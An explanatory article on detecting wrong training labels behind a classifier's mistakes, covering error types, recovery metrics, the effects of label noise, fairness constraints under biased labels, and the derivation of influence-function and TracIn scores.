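# Tracing a classifier's mistakes to wrong training labels: detection methods and how well they recover bad labels

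## What a label error is and how recovery of bad labels is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as comments into toxic and harmless, or pictures of digits into 0 through 9. It learns from a training set, a collection of examples that people or other programs have already labeled with a class. Some of those labels are wrong, and a classifier that learns from them can repeat the error. Researchers have developed methods that work backwards from a trained classifier to the training labels most likely to be wrong. They call this task label error detection, annotation error detection or training set debugging.

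Perspective API, a tool from Jigsaw and Google that scores online comments for toxicity, shows why someone would want to trace a classifier's mistakes to wrong training labels. In *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, Han and Tsvetkov (2020) collected about 3,000 social media posts that annotators had judged offensive to some group of people, but that Perspective scored on average no higher than ordinary Reddit posts. One racist joke received 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Han and Tsvetkov call such insults veiled because their wording looks innocuous. Since Perspective makes this mistake repeatedly, its owners might reasonably suspect that the training set contains veiled insults labeled as harmless, and want to find them.

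### Labels, losses and trusted examples

A training label is the class recorded for a training example. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits the recorded label. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that label, which is about 0.1 when the probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training takes small steps in the opposite direction. This procedure doesn't check whether the label is correct, so a veiled insult marked harmless moves the parameters towards "harmless" just as if the label were right.

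Developers usually keep some examples out of training. They use a validation set to compare models and settings, but its labels can be wrong too. A trusted set is smaller and more reliable because someone has checked every label in it. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, assume that experts do this checking at considerable expense, so there are far too few trusted items to train a good model on. The trusted items, which are often examples the model gets wrong, are instead used to measure how a given training point affects the model.

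*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues), a benchmark for label quality, gives the standard definition of a label error, which is that the label y recorded in the dataset differs from the label y\* that the example should have. This definition assumes a single right label, as do most experiments on recovering bad labels, but much of human language doesn't have one. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) separates errors from ambiguity using a well-known collection of news text in which annotators marked names. Marking the South African city of Durban as a person is an error. In "They were visiting relatives", by contrast, "visiting" can be a verb or an adjective, and neither choice is an error. Annotators can still resolve an ambiguity inconsistently, as when they marked "Wimbledon" as a location in the body of an article and as "miscellaneous" in its headline. *VariErr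 NLI* (2024) tries to separate errors from legitimate disagreement between annotators.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The simplest error pattern is the uniform flip. Each label has the same probability ε of being wrong, and every wrong class is equally likely, so with k classes each wrong class has probability ε/(k−1). Klie and colleagues produced errors of this kind in a set of travel enquiries sorted into 22 types by changing the type of a random 5% of them.

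In a class-dependent flip, the probabilities of wrong labels vary with the true class. For example, a tenth of the wolves in an animal dataset might be labeled as huskies, while nearly all the other labels are correct. In both uniform and class-dependent flips, once the true class is fixed, an example's features don't affect these probabilities (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025, *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*).

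Errors can also gather in a subgroup. Earlier work on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants had suggested a bias towards declining the young. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 620 applicants over 25, took its decisions as the truth, and compared them with the recorded decisions for 340 other applicants, half of them 25 or younger. They counted 96 disagreements as label errors. (The count includes any mistakes made by the reference classifier, so it is not a clean measure of the bias.)

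A random label error occurs independently of the example's features. A systematic label error recurs across examples that share something recognisable, such as a class, subgroup, annotator or labelling rule.

The source of label errors strongly affects how scattered they are. An inattentive annotator who hits the wrong key produces nearly uniform flips, but ambiguous guidelines do not. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier, reports that imprecise instructions make annotators rely on their own judgement, which produces inconsistent labels. A single annotator can also have a consistent weakness, such as poor eyesight. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by blurring 400 images of digits before a neural network labelled them, and 133 of the labels were wrong.

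Labelling rules produce the most regular errors. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) gives the example of a rule that marks any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive, and so mislabels every review that calls a film "far from pleasant". Stanford DAWN's *Using Provenance to Debug Training Data for Software 2.0* adds that rules for recognising street addresses in one country do badly on addresses from another. Rules that draw on the same database also tend to fail together, so their agreement can be mistaken for independent confirmation. Labels that come from another model repeat that model's systematic errors. Bad labels planted by attackers are a different problem and are out of scope here.

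Label errors can be more or less systematic. If a tenth of the wolves are mislabelled, those wolves may still be a random selection, and the correct labels on the rest contradict the error. If every wolf photographed in snow is mislabelled, no correctly labelled example of that kind is left to contradict it. Because such data look self-consistent, Zhang and colleagues expect systematic errors to be much harder to detect. It also matters how much of the pattern appears in the model's input. In the loan experiment, they removed age from the data before training, so a pattern that is obvious in the full records reaches the model only through other features that correlate with age. An annotator who has one fixed misconception and labels a random twentieth of the data makes errors that are consistent in content but thinly spread.

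### From a mistake to a repaired training set

Debugging involves observing the classifier's mistakes, scoring the training points, inspecting the most suspect ones, correcting their labels and then retraining. Han and Tsvetkov carried out all of these steps. They had no access to Perspective's training data, so they trained a "student" model to imitate Perspective on roughly 12,000 posts, including 2,000 veiled insults labelled harmless. The student had the same weakness as Perspective, recognising 97.2% of overtly offensive test posts but only 1.2% of veiled ones.

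They then took another 100 veiled insults as a trusted set and scored every training post by its estimated contribution to the student's wrong answers on those 100 (a later section explains how such scores work). They simulated human inspection of the posts by using existing annotations. With their best scoring method, the 2,000 most suspect posts included 961 of the mislabelled insults. After they corrected those labels and retrained the student, it recognised 37.5% of the veiled insults in the test set.

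The search for wrong labels can also start without a known classifier mistake. Markov and colleagues periodically split their training data in two, train a model on each half, and flag every example whose label disagrees with the prediction of the model trained on the other half. They check a random sample of the flagged examples, and if more than 30% of the sample is mislabeled, annotators relabel all the flagged examples.

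OpenAI's routine looks for wrong labels wherever they are, but the owner of a misbehaving classifier wants to know what caused a particular mistake, and the cause may not be a wrong label. Markov and colleagues found that their models might classify the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hateful. They tentatively traced this to 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 of them undesired and only 4 safe. The labels may all have been correct, and the mixture misled the model. Zhang and colleagues list other reasons a model can misclassify a trusted example even when the training labels are correct: the model may be too simple for the true boundary between classes, the training data may hardly cover that region, or an overly flexible model may have fitted chance variation. A label can also be wrong without causing any noticed mistake. A method can therefore be good at finding wrong labels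 and poor at explaining mistakes, or the reverse, and most of the published figures concern the search for wrong labels.

### Measuring recovery

Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and an inspector has time to check 100. If a method flags 100 labels and 40 of them are wrong, its recall, the share of all wrong labels found, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, is 40 out of 100, or 40%. A random choice of 100 labels would include 5 wrong ones on average, for a recall of 10% and a precision of 5%.

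Neither precision nor recall is very informative alone. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) tested a naive procedure that sends a reviewer every object a detector reports but the annotations lack. Its recall was at least 98% on four image datasets, but its precision was between 0.4% and 2.1%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. For the inspector's 100 labels, F1 is 0.53.

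All three measures depend on where the inspector stops checking. Many methods produce a ranking without a stopping point, so researchers also use measures that cover the whole list. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each position where a bad label appears, and it approximates the area under the precision-recall curve. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen bad label ranks above a randomly chosen good one; random guessing gives 0.5.

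Klie and colleagues discourage using the ROC measure for this task because it makes a method look better than it is when errors are rare, and the inspector's case shows why. If the order is random within the 100 checked labels and within the 900 unchecked ones, the area under the ROC curve is about 0.87, which looks excellent, but average precision is roughly 0.36. The two figures differ because the 60 good labels the inspector checks are a small fraction of the 950 good labels but more than half of the 100 labels checked.

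*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) instead sets the number of labels checked equal to the number of errors. It reports the share of errors still in the data afterwards, which is 1 minus recall. A perfect method leaves none, while a random one leaves 95% if 5% of labels are wrong. Precision and recall are then equal, since both divide the number of errors found by the same total, and F1 equals them too.

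Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many labels are wrong, so a method has to set its threshold without that number and can miss many errors as a result. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that confident learning, a widely used method that compares labels with a model's predicted probabilities, often ranks suspect labels about as well as its rival but flags too few of them. On one set of chest X-rays, it flagged 42.3% of the mislabelled images. Myrtakis and colleagues set the threshold for their F1 scores from the known error rate, so their figures don't reflect this difficulty.

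### Why experimenters plant the errors

Measuring recall requires knowing how many bad labels the whole dataset contains, so somebody has to check every example. Goswami and colleagues point out that experts who review only the flagged examples can measure precision but not recall. The measured precision also depends on the reviewers. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) asked crowd workers to re-examine 1,310 film reviews that confident learning had flagged, with stricter safeguards than before against careless or fraudulent answers. The share of flags counted as errors fell from 55% under the original procedure to 41% under the new one.

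Most experimenters take a dataset they believe to be clean and change some of the labels themselves. They then know which labels are wrong, can choose the error rate, and can repeat the test. But if the original data already contained errors, a correct detection of one of them is counted as a false alarm.

The larger worry is that planted errors are too easy to detect. Uniform flips are the simplest to plant, and Myrtakis and colleagues observe that researchers have often tested influence-based methods only on these. Klie and colleagues found that many methods exceeded an average precision of 0.9 on travel enquiries with randomly flipped labels, while the best reached about 0.4 on tweets where real disagreements between annotators were counted as errors. The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough.

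Chong and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by putting different kinds of label error into the same set of tweets. Some were uniform or class-dependent flips. Others were labels from real annotators that disagreed with the final label, and one procedure adopted all of a single worker's dissenting labels at a time. The flipped labels had high losses that stood apart from the rest, but the losses of the human errors overlapped heavily with those of correct labels, which makes human errors much harder to detect by looking for high loss.

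Some datasets contain real, known errors, but in some of them the errors were found with an earlier detection method. In the film reviews that Klie and colleagues used, confident learning flagged labels as possible errors and crowd workers confirmed which were wrong. Any error that confident learning missed counts as a correct label, which gives similar methods an advantage.

To find real label errors, Penquitt and colleagues had people annotate four image datasets again, largely from scratch. Three methods built to detect label errors, which their developers had mostly tested on planted errors, reached F1 scores between 0.10 and 0.37. On every dataset, all three did worse than simply ranking the object detector's unmatched detections by its confidence. Most of the real errors were objects that annotators had missed or boxes they had drawn badly, and at most 2.6% of the original annotations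 had the wrong class. This is good evidence that success on planted errors may not carry over to real ones, but it is weaker evidence about wrong class labels in particular.

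## How random and systematic label errors change a classifier

A classifier with plenty of data and enough flexibility reproduces the proportions in its training labels. If 70% of the examples that look a certain way are labeled "toxic", it gives such inputs a 70% probability of being toxic. In this ideal case, label errors change the classifier's predictions by changing those proportions.

### Uniform flips

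Take inputs that look alike, and let p be the true probability that one of them belongs to a given class. Let K be the number of classes and e the flip rate. An example can carry this class's label because it belongs there and kept its label, with probability p(1 − e), or because it belongs elsewhere and its label happened to land here, with probability (1 − p) × e/(K − 1). The observed probability q is the sum:

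q = e/(K − 1) + p × (1 − Ke/(K − 1))

This is a straight line in p that rises as long as e is below (K − 1)/K. The most probable class therefore stays the most probable, so the classifier's best guess and accuracy don't change, but its confidence falls. With ten classes and 20% of labels wrong, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.72, while 0.1 stays at 0.1. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) call (K − 1)/K the tipping point in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. It is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.

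Below the tipping point, random label flips act much like a smaller training set, because they narrow the gap between classes and make it harder to detect with limited data. With two classes and a flip rate of e, flips multiply the distance between p and one half by 1 − 2e. The classifier therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples to tell whether p is above or below one half, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

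### One-way flips

Suppose there are two classes and annotators record 20% of the positives as negatives, but never the reverse. If an input is positive with probability p, its recorded label is positive with probability 0.8p, which exceeds one half only when p exceeds 0.625. An input with p = 0.6 has only a 0.48 probability of a positive label, so the classifier learns to predict negative, and more data labeled the same way won't correct the error.

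The harm depends on how many inputs have p between 0.5 and 0.625. Clear-cut positives are still classified correctly, so a task in which nearly every case is clear-cut is almost unaffected. In general, if a share v of positives is mislabelled, the classifier predicts positive only when p exceeds 1/(2(1 − v)). At v = 50% this threshold reaches 1, and the classifier stops predicting positives altogether. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) introduced this kind of error into a set of chest X-rays by labelling 20% of the patients with fluid around the lungs as free of it.

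When some positives are mislabelled as negative but not the reverse, the classifier still ranks inputs in the right order. Anyone who knows the flip rate can correct for the errors by lowering the cut-off, for example from 0.5 to 0.4 if 20% of positives are flipped. If only one group's positives are affected, each group needs its own cut-off.

Having more than two classes offers less protection when all the mislabeled examples in a class get the same wrong label. Suppose 45% of a class's examples are mislabeled. If the errors are spread evenly over nine other classes, the correct label leads each wrong one by 55% to 5%, but if they all go to one class, it leads by only 55% to 45%. Oyen and colleagues therefore put the tipping point for class-dependent errors as low as 50%, regardless of the number of classes. Their formula assumes that errors between classes are equally common in both directions,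 so it doesn't account for one-way errors, which can make a classifier get borderline cases wrong at much lower error rates.

### Errors concentrated in a subgroup

Suppose a training set of 10,000 examples contains a subgroup of 200 that the classifier can recognise from their features, and 160 of those 200 carry the same wrong label. The overall label error rate is only 1.6%, but the wrong label is the majority within the subgroup, so the classifier's best guess is wrong for every member, including the 40 that were labelled correctly.

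This barely lowers average accuracy. If the classifier would otherwise get 95% of inputs right, both inside and outside the subgroup, but gets the whole subgroup wrong, its accuracy falls to 0.98 × 95%, or 93.1%. Even that small drop appears only if the test labels are correct. If the same annotators labelled the training and test data, the wrong rule matches about 80% of the subgroup's test labels and the right rule only 20%, so a classifier scores higher by following the wrong rule.

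If the same 160 errors are scattered at random over the 10,000 examples, the subgroup receives about three of them. The other 197 labels far outnumber those three, so the best guess doesn't change. The harm therefore depends much more on the error rate among examples similar to the input than on the overall error rate. Han and Tsvetkov's imitation of Perspective was an extreme case, since every veiled insult in its training set had the label "harmless".

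The calculation assumes that the classifier can separate the subgroup from everyone else. If it can't, the 160 wrong labels mix with correct labels on similar examples outside the subgroup. The classifier then makes fewer mistakes on the subgroup, but it also makes some on those similar examples.

Oyen and colleagues study the general case, in which the probability that a label is flipped depends on the example's features. In the worst arrangement, the errors fall on the clearest examples of a class and all use the most plausible wrong label, which creates a false boundary deep inside the class. In their test of this arrangement on artificial two-dimensional data, a small neural network lost significant accuracy with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong.

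### What memorisation changes

All three calculations assume that the classifier averages over similar examples. A large neural network can instead fit each training label separately. *ChronoSelect* (2025) summarises older research showing that networks can memorise a whole dataset even when its labels are random, but tend to learn simple, general patterns first and fit the wrong labels later. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) changed 40% of the labels in some classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, to a partner class, such as truck to automobile. After 40 passes through the data, a small vision model reproduced between 99.3% and 100% of the wrong labels.

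Models usually learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, which is one reason to stop training early, but this order isn't universal. On the arithmetic tasks in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models memorised wrong labels faster than correct ones, and performance on new problems improved only much later. Stopping early there would have produced a model that had memorised the wrong labels but had not yet improved on new problems.

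Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested how memorised label errors affect predictions on new inputs. They sorted the CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and objects and labelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made 3% of all labels wrong. They trained a network until it fitted every training label. The network classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected, even though the labels didn't identify which animals were cats. A classifier that predicted the most common label for cats would have classified them all as animals, since 70% of the training cats were labelled correctly.

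Nakkiran and Bansal describe such a network as picking a label at random, with each label's probability matching its observed frequency, whereas an ideal classifier would pick the most common label. They prove a version of this for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example. For neural networks it is a conjecture with considerable experimental support.

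A classifier that memorises its training labels has no tipping point below which label errors do no harm. Uniform flips at 20% would cause mistakes on about 20% of clear-cut inputs. In the subgroup of 200, about 80% of predictions would be wrong instead of all of them. Memorisation makes scattered errors much more harmful than the first calculation implies, and concentrated errors slightly less harmful. In practice, most models do some averaging and some memorising, so the effect of label errors on them has to be measured.

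### Measured losses

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and systematic label errors at the same error rate. They fine-tuned a language model with about 395 million parameters to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Trained on 2,818 messages with their original labels, the model answered 86.9% of 1,065 test items correctly. They then replaced some training labels, either with a random other option or with the option that the clean model most often confuses with the right one. In the second case, for example, they relabelled a block of questions about logging in as questions about passwords. They also trained a much simpler classifier, based on word and letter counts, on the same wrong labels. Its accuracy with the original labels was 85.9%.

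| Labels replaced | Language model, change in points | Word-count classifier, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, random option | −0.2 | −3.1 |
| 20%, random option | −3.4 | −6.9 |
| 40%, random option | −8.7 | −19.5 |
| 20%, most confusable option | −7.4 | −10.1 |
| 40%, most confusable option | not run | −35.1 |

At a rate of 20%, consistent errors reduced the language model's accuracy more than twice as much as random ones. With random flips, training on the full set of 2,818 messages gave slightly better accuracy than training on 987 messages with their original labels. With confusable flips, the model was no more accurate than when trained on 564 messages with their original labels. The word-count classifier's collapse at 40% also fits the theory, since the tipping point for flips to a single partner is 50%.

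These figures are less precise than they look because each result for the language model under label errors comes from one training run. The 10% result is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points. A language model also wrote all the messages and labels. Khan and Misri didn't test errors that always move a class's examples to the same randomly chosen wrong class, so their experiment can't separate the harm from consistent errors from the harm from plausible ones.

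The AQuA benchmark of Goswami and colleagues covers far more data, and its results are less consistent. For models trained without any cleaning, it reports F1 scores averaged over several flip rates up to 40%. On handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes, uniform flips lowered F1 from 64.8 to 62.6, while class-dependent flips lowered it to 43.9. Uniform flips did more harm on film reviews, lowering F1 from 84.9 to 69.3, while class-dependent flips left it at 87.1, slightly above the clean result. The number of classes may explain part of this, because reviews have only two, and a 40% random flip rate is close to the 50% at which two-class labels carry no information. It can't explain all of it, because class-dependent flips did more harm than uniform ones on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending that also has two classes (54.3 against 65.6).

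Errors that depend on an example's features had a more consistent effect. F1 was lower with these errors than with uniform flips on 14 of the 16 datasets, typically by about 3 points. This agrees with the argument that local error rates matter most, although the difference is small.

Myrtakis and colleagues cite Oyen and colleagues for a larger drop, of up to about 20% in test accuracy when 20% of labels have class-dependent errors, but Oyen and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 results don't show it. With 20% of labels moved to a single partner class, accuracy was still between 86% and 91%. It fell to between 57% and 83% with 40% of labels wrong, and to between 12% and 23% with 60% wrong. This collapse is about where we would expect it if the tipping point is 50%. All of these networks used training methods designed to resist label errors, so a network trained without them might lose more accuracy.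 The sharp losses at 10% and 20% that Oyen and colleagues stress come from worst-case errors on artificial points. On CIFAR-10, feature-dependent errors at 20% left accuracy between 87% and 90%, so they did no clear extra harm at that rate.

### Whether larger and pretrained models suffer less

More data seems to help against random errors, as the theory predicts. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that wrong labels had almost no effect on an image classifier trained from scratch on the 1.28 million pictures of ImageNet, while the same kind of model degraded on subsets with 10 or 100 classes. The experimenters attribute the difference to the amount of correct data. But the full set also has 1,000 classes, which by itself raises the tipping point for uniform flips to 99.9%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

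Pretraining helps too. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that networks pretrained on unlabeled images were more accurate after training on wrong labels than networks trained from scratch, and that the advantage grew with the error rate. The kind of pretraining seems to matter less. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine models, eight of them pretrained, to label each pixel of satellite and aerial images, and found no choice of pretraining data that made a model consistently more robust. They also compared four types of label error, each adjusted to damage the labels equally. Random offsets of the label map harmed the models least on all nine datasets in the comparison. These offsets can partly cancel out across images, whereas missing objects and coarse outlines recur in the same way.

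The evidence on how model size changes the effect of label errors is weak. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Qwen2 with 500 million and Llama-2 with 7 billion, none of them recent. When 40% of the labels on positive and negative reviews were wrong, Llama-2 lost 9 points of accuracy, GPT-2 lost 16 and Qwen2 lost 37. On question answering, where the wrong labels were random answers, Llama-2 lost 12 points and GPT-2 only 4, though GPT-2 started from a much lower score. Some of the results must be due to chance, since Llama-2 classified reviews better with 30% of labels wrong than with none. The three models also come from different families with different pretraining, so even a consistent trend with size would not have shown that size was the cause.

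Fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters might limit memorisation. Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that such methods were generally more robust at error rates of 20% to 60%. In the GPT-2 experiment, however, the method made little difference at a 40% error rate. Accuracy was 73.9% with the added parameters and 75.5% with full fine-tuning.

All these tests of model size and fine-tuning method used randomly replaced labels. There is less reason to expect a stronger model to resist consistent errors, because a model that recognises a mislabelled subgroup more easily can also learn the wrong rule for it more easily. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* mentions only one direct warning, a 2022 finding by Zhu and colleagues that BERT, an early pretrained language model, withstood artificial label errors but degraded substantially under realistic ones that depended on the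 text.

### Why fairness constraints can fail to repair biased labels

When the mislabelled subgroup is a group of people, an obvious remedy is to require the classifier to treat groups alike, but most such requirements are computed from the recorded labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) works out when this makes the remedy fail. In its model of labelling bias, group A has correct labels, but each positive member of the smaller group B is labelled negative with probability v. The true share of positives is the same in both groups.

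Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group B deserve a loan and the features identify exactly which ones, but the records wrongly list 10 of them as undeserving. A perfect classifier approves all 50. According to the records, it approves all 40 deserving people and 10 of the 60 undeserving ones, a false positive rate of 17%. In group A, its false positive rate is zero. The perfect classifier therefore violates Equalized Odds, a constraint that requires both groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

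Equal Opportunity demands only equal true positive rates, and the perfect classifier passes, with 100% in both groups. This works because the flips strike B's positives at random, so those that remain are still representative. The constraint also blocks the easy mistake of rejecting everyone in B, since the classifier would then have to reject everyone in A as well, at a great cost in accuracy. Blum and Stangl prove that training under Equal Opportunity recovers the best classifier whenever

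(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2v) − η) > 0,

where r is group B's share of the population and η is the error rate of even the best classifier. If B makes up a quarter of the population and η is below one third, this holds for every v below 1. Without the constraint, a classifier facing v = 80% would reject all of B.

Jørgensen and colleagues cite Blum and Stangl for the claim that fairness criteria fail under labelling bias, but omit the criterion that succeeds. Blum and Stangl do count Demographic Parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, among the failures. However, their worked example relies on positives missing from the data. If labels are only flipped, the perfect classifier's approval rates stay equal, so the example doesn't show that Demographic Parity fails under labelling bias.

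The positive result requires unlimited data, equal true rates of positives across groups, and errors that fall evenly on B's positives. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends it to arbitrary data distributions, provided the best classifier is fair and robust. If annotators mostly reject B's borderline applicants, the remaining positives are not representative of B's true positives, and the argument for Equal Opportunity no longer holds.

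Another repair is to give extra weight to B's recorded positives. In the loan example, a weight of 1.5 makes 40 positives count as 60, which matches the 60 recorded negatives and restores the true proportion. But this repair sets the weight by comparing the two groups' totals, which can give the wrong weight. Suppose B truly has 200 positives and 600 negatives, two thirds of the negatives never enter the data, and annotators mark half the positives as negative. The records then show 100 positives and 300 negatives. That is still 25% positive, the same as in group A, so someone comparing the groups would make no correction even though half of B's positives have the wrong label.

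## How influence scores are calculated

Fairness constraints and reweighting try to offset wrong labels without identifying them. To identify them, a developer can start from a reference case, a trusted example that the classifier often gets wrong, and estimate how much each training example contributes to the mistake. The direct method is leave-one-out retraining, in which the developer deletes one training example, retrains the classifier, and measures how the loss on the reference case changes.

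Leave-one-out retraining needs one training run per example. With 50,000 examples and an hour per run, that is almost six years of computing. Even more runs are needed to average out chance, because two runs on the same data can differ by more than the effect of one example. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check on GPT2-small, a small language model, that measured the effects of only 50 training examples. The check averaged over 50 random seeds and took 2,550 training runs. An influence score replaces retraining with a calculation on the trained model.

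### Deriving the score

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from 1970s robust statistics. They calculate how the trained parameters would change if an example were given slightly more weight, instead of deleting the example.

Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise R(θ), the average loss over n training examples. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises

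R(θ) + ε L(z, θ),

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Call the new best parameters θ(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

As ε changes, the parameters have to move in a way that keeps this equation true. Differentiating it with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H θ′(0) + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0, and therefore θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It limits how far extra weight on z moves the parameters in directions that would quickly raise the loss on the other training examples.

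The chain rule turns this movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on a reference case r:

influence score of z on r = −∇L(r, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

Deleting z removes its weight of 1/n, which corresponds to ε = −1/n. The predicted change in the loss on r is therefore the score times −1/n.

A positive score means that extra weight on z raises the loss on r, so z is harmful if r is correctly labeled. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a review by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), uses the same sign convention, but many papers reverse it. In *LoRIF*, for example, a positive score means that removing the example should raise the loss, so the example is helpful. Koh and Liang themselves plot their scores with the sign reversed.

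For logistic regression with two classes, Koh and Liang show that the size of the score is the product of three quantities: the probability the model assigns to the wrong class on the reference case, the probability it assigns to the class other than the training example's recorded label, and the similarity of the two examples' features, adjusted by the Hessian. A mislabelled example often scores high because the model still gives its recorded label a low probability. This effect weakens if the model has learned to reproduce the wrong label.

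### Ten records with one wrong label

In a simple example, ten training records have identical features and should all have the label 0, but one has the wrong label 1. Because the features are identical, the model outputs the same number t for each record. If the loss on each record is ½(t − y)², where y is the recorded label, the t that minimizes the total loss is the mean of the labels, 0.1.

The gradient of the loss on a record is t − y, which is −0.9 for the wrong record and 0.1 for each of the others. The second derivative is 1 for every record, so H is 1. Extra weight on the wrong record therefore raises t at a rate of 0.9, and removing the record should lower t by 0.9/10, or 0.09. The exact decrease is 0.1, because the remaining labels are all 0.

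The formula misses a tenth of the effect because it keeps H fixed, although the deleted record was one of the ten that contribute to H. Without that record, H falls to 0.9, and 0.09/0.9 gives exactly 0.1. This correction is a Newton step. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) shows that it is exact for any quadratic loss, but it requires inverting H again for every deletion.

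A reference case with the same features and the correct label 0 has a loss of ½ × 0.1², or 0.005, and a gradient of 0.1. The wrong record has an influence score of 0.09 and each correct record has a score of −0.01, so the wrong record ranks first. But the score gives a poor estimate of how much the loss will change. It implies that removing the wrong record will lower the loss by 0.009, which is more than the whole loss. The loss actually falls by 0.005, because the loss curve flattens as t approaches 0.

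### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which avoids the Hessian by looking at how the model was trained. Training on z with step size η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ). To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on r by η∇L(r, θ)·∇L(z, θ). TracIn adds these amounts up over saved stages of training, called checkpoints:

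TracIn(z, r) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ)·∇L(r, θᵢ).

An idealised version measures the actual change in r's loss at every training step, so the contributions of all training examples add up exactly to the fall in that loss during training. The practical version uses a few checkpoints instead of every step and ignores the order in which the examples came up. The straight-line approximation itself seems to introduce little error. On a network for handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the approximate and actual changes in loss at each step.

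A positive TracIn score means that z lowered the loss, so the sign has to be reversed to match the influence score. Suppose two checkpoints were saved while training on the ten records, at t = 0.5 and then t = 0.1, both with step size 1. With the sign reversed, the wrong record scores 0.25 at the first checkpoint and 0.09 at the second, for a total of 0.34. Each correct record has a total of −0.26. Most of each total comes from the first checkpoint, when the reference case still had a large loss. Garima and colleagues also found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last one, because gradients are small by the end.

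TracIn uses the history of training and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. Garima and colleagues argue that deleting one of many near copies in a dataset is likely to have no effect, even though the copies matter a great deal together. TracIn instead counts each copy's contribution separately. This could help it find label errors that recur across similar examples, although the argument alone doesn't show that it does.

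Because TracIn drops the Hessian, it ignores how the other training examples resist a change. Koh and Liang demonstrate the problem with a logistic regression that separates the digits 1 and 7. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appears helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 appears harmful, because pixel values are never negative and the sign of the product depends only on the labels. Many of the 7s were actually harmful. A 7 wrongly labelled as 1 would have a harmful score, but so would every correctly labelled 1, so only the sizes of the scores could distinguish them.

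### Shortcuts for large models

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. For a million parameters that is a trillion entries, and many modern models have billions of parameters. With n training examples, building the matrix takes about np² operations and inverting it takes about p³. Researchers therefore approximate the inverse, calculate it for fewer parameters, or leave it out.

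The score requires only the vector H⁻¹∇L(r, θ₀), not the whole inverse. A program can calculate this vector once per reference case and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. To find the vector, the conjugate gradient method searches for one that H maps onto ∇L(r, θ₀), using products of H with other vectors, called Hessian-vector products. Each product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along the vector being multiplied, and software can compute it in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without building H. Each step of the search normally goes through the whole training set.

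LiSSA is a faster method that uses a matrix version of the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. It estimates each term from a few randomly chosen examples. For 55,000 images of digits, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten runs of 5,000 steps each. Even one run identified the most influential examples, though with more noise.

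A neural network's Hessian often has no usable inverse. Researchers usually replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a small number λ, called damping, to each diagonal entry. Grosse and colleagues did this for large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

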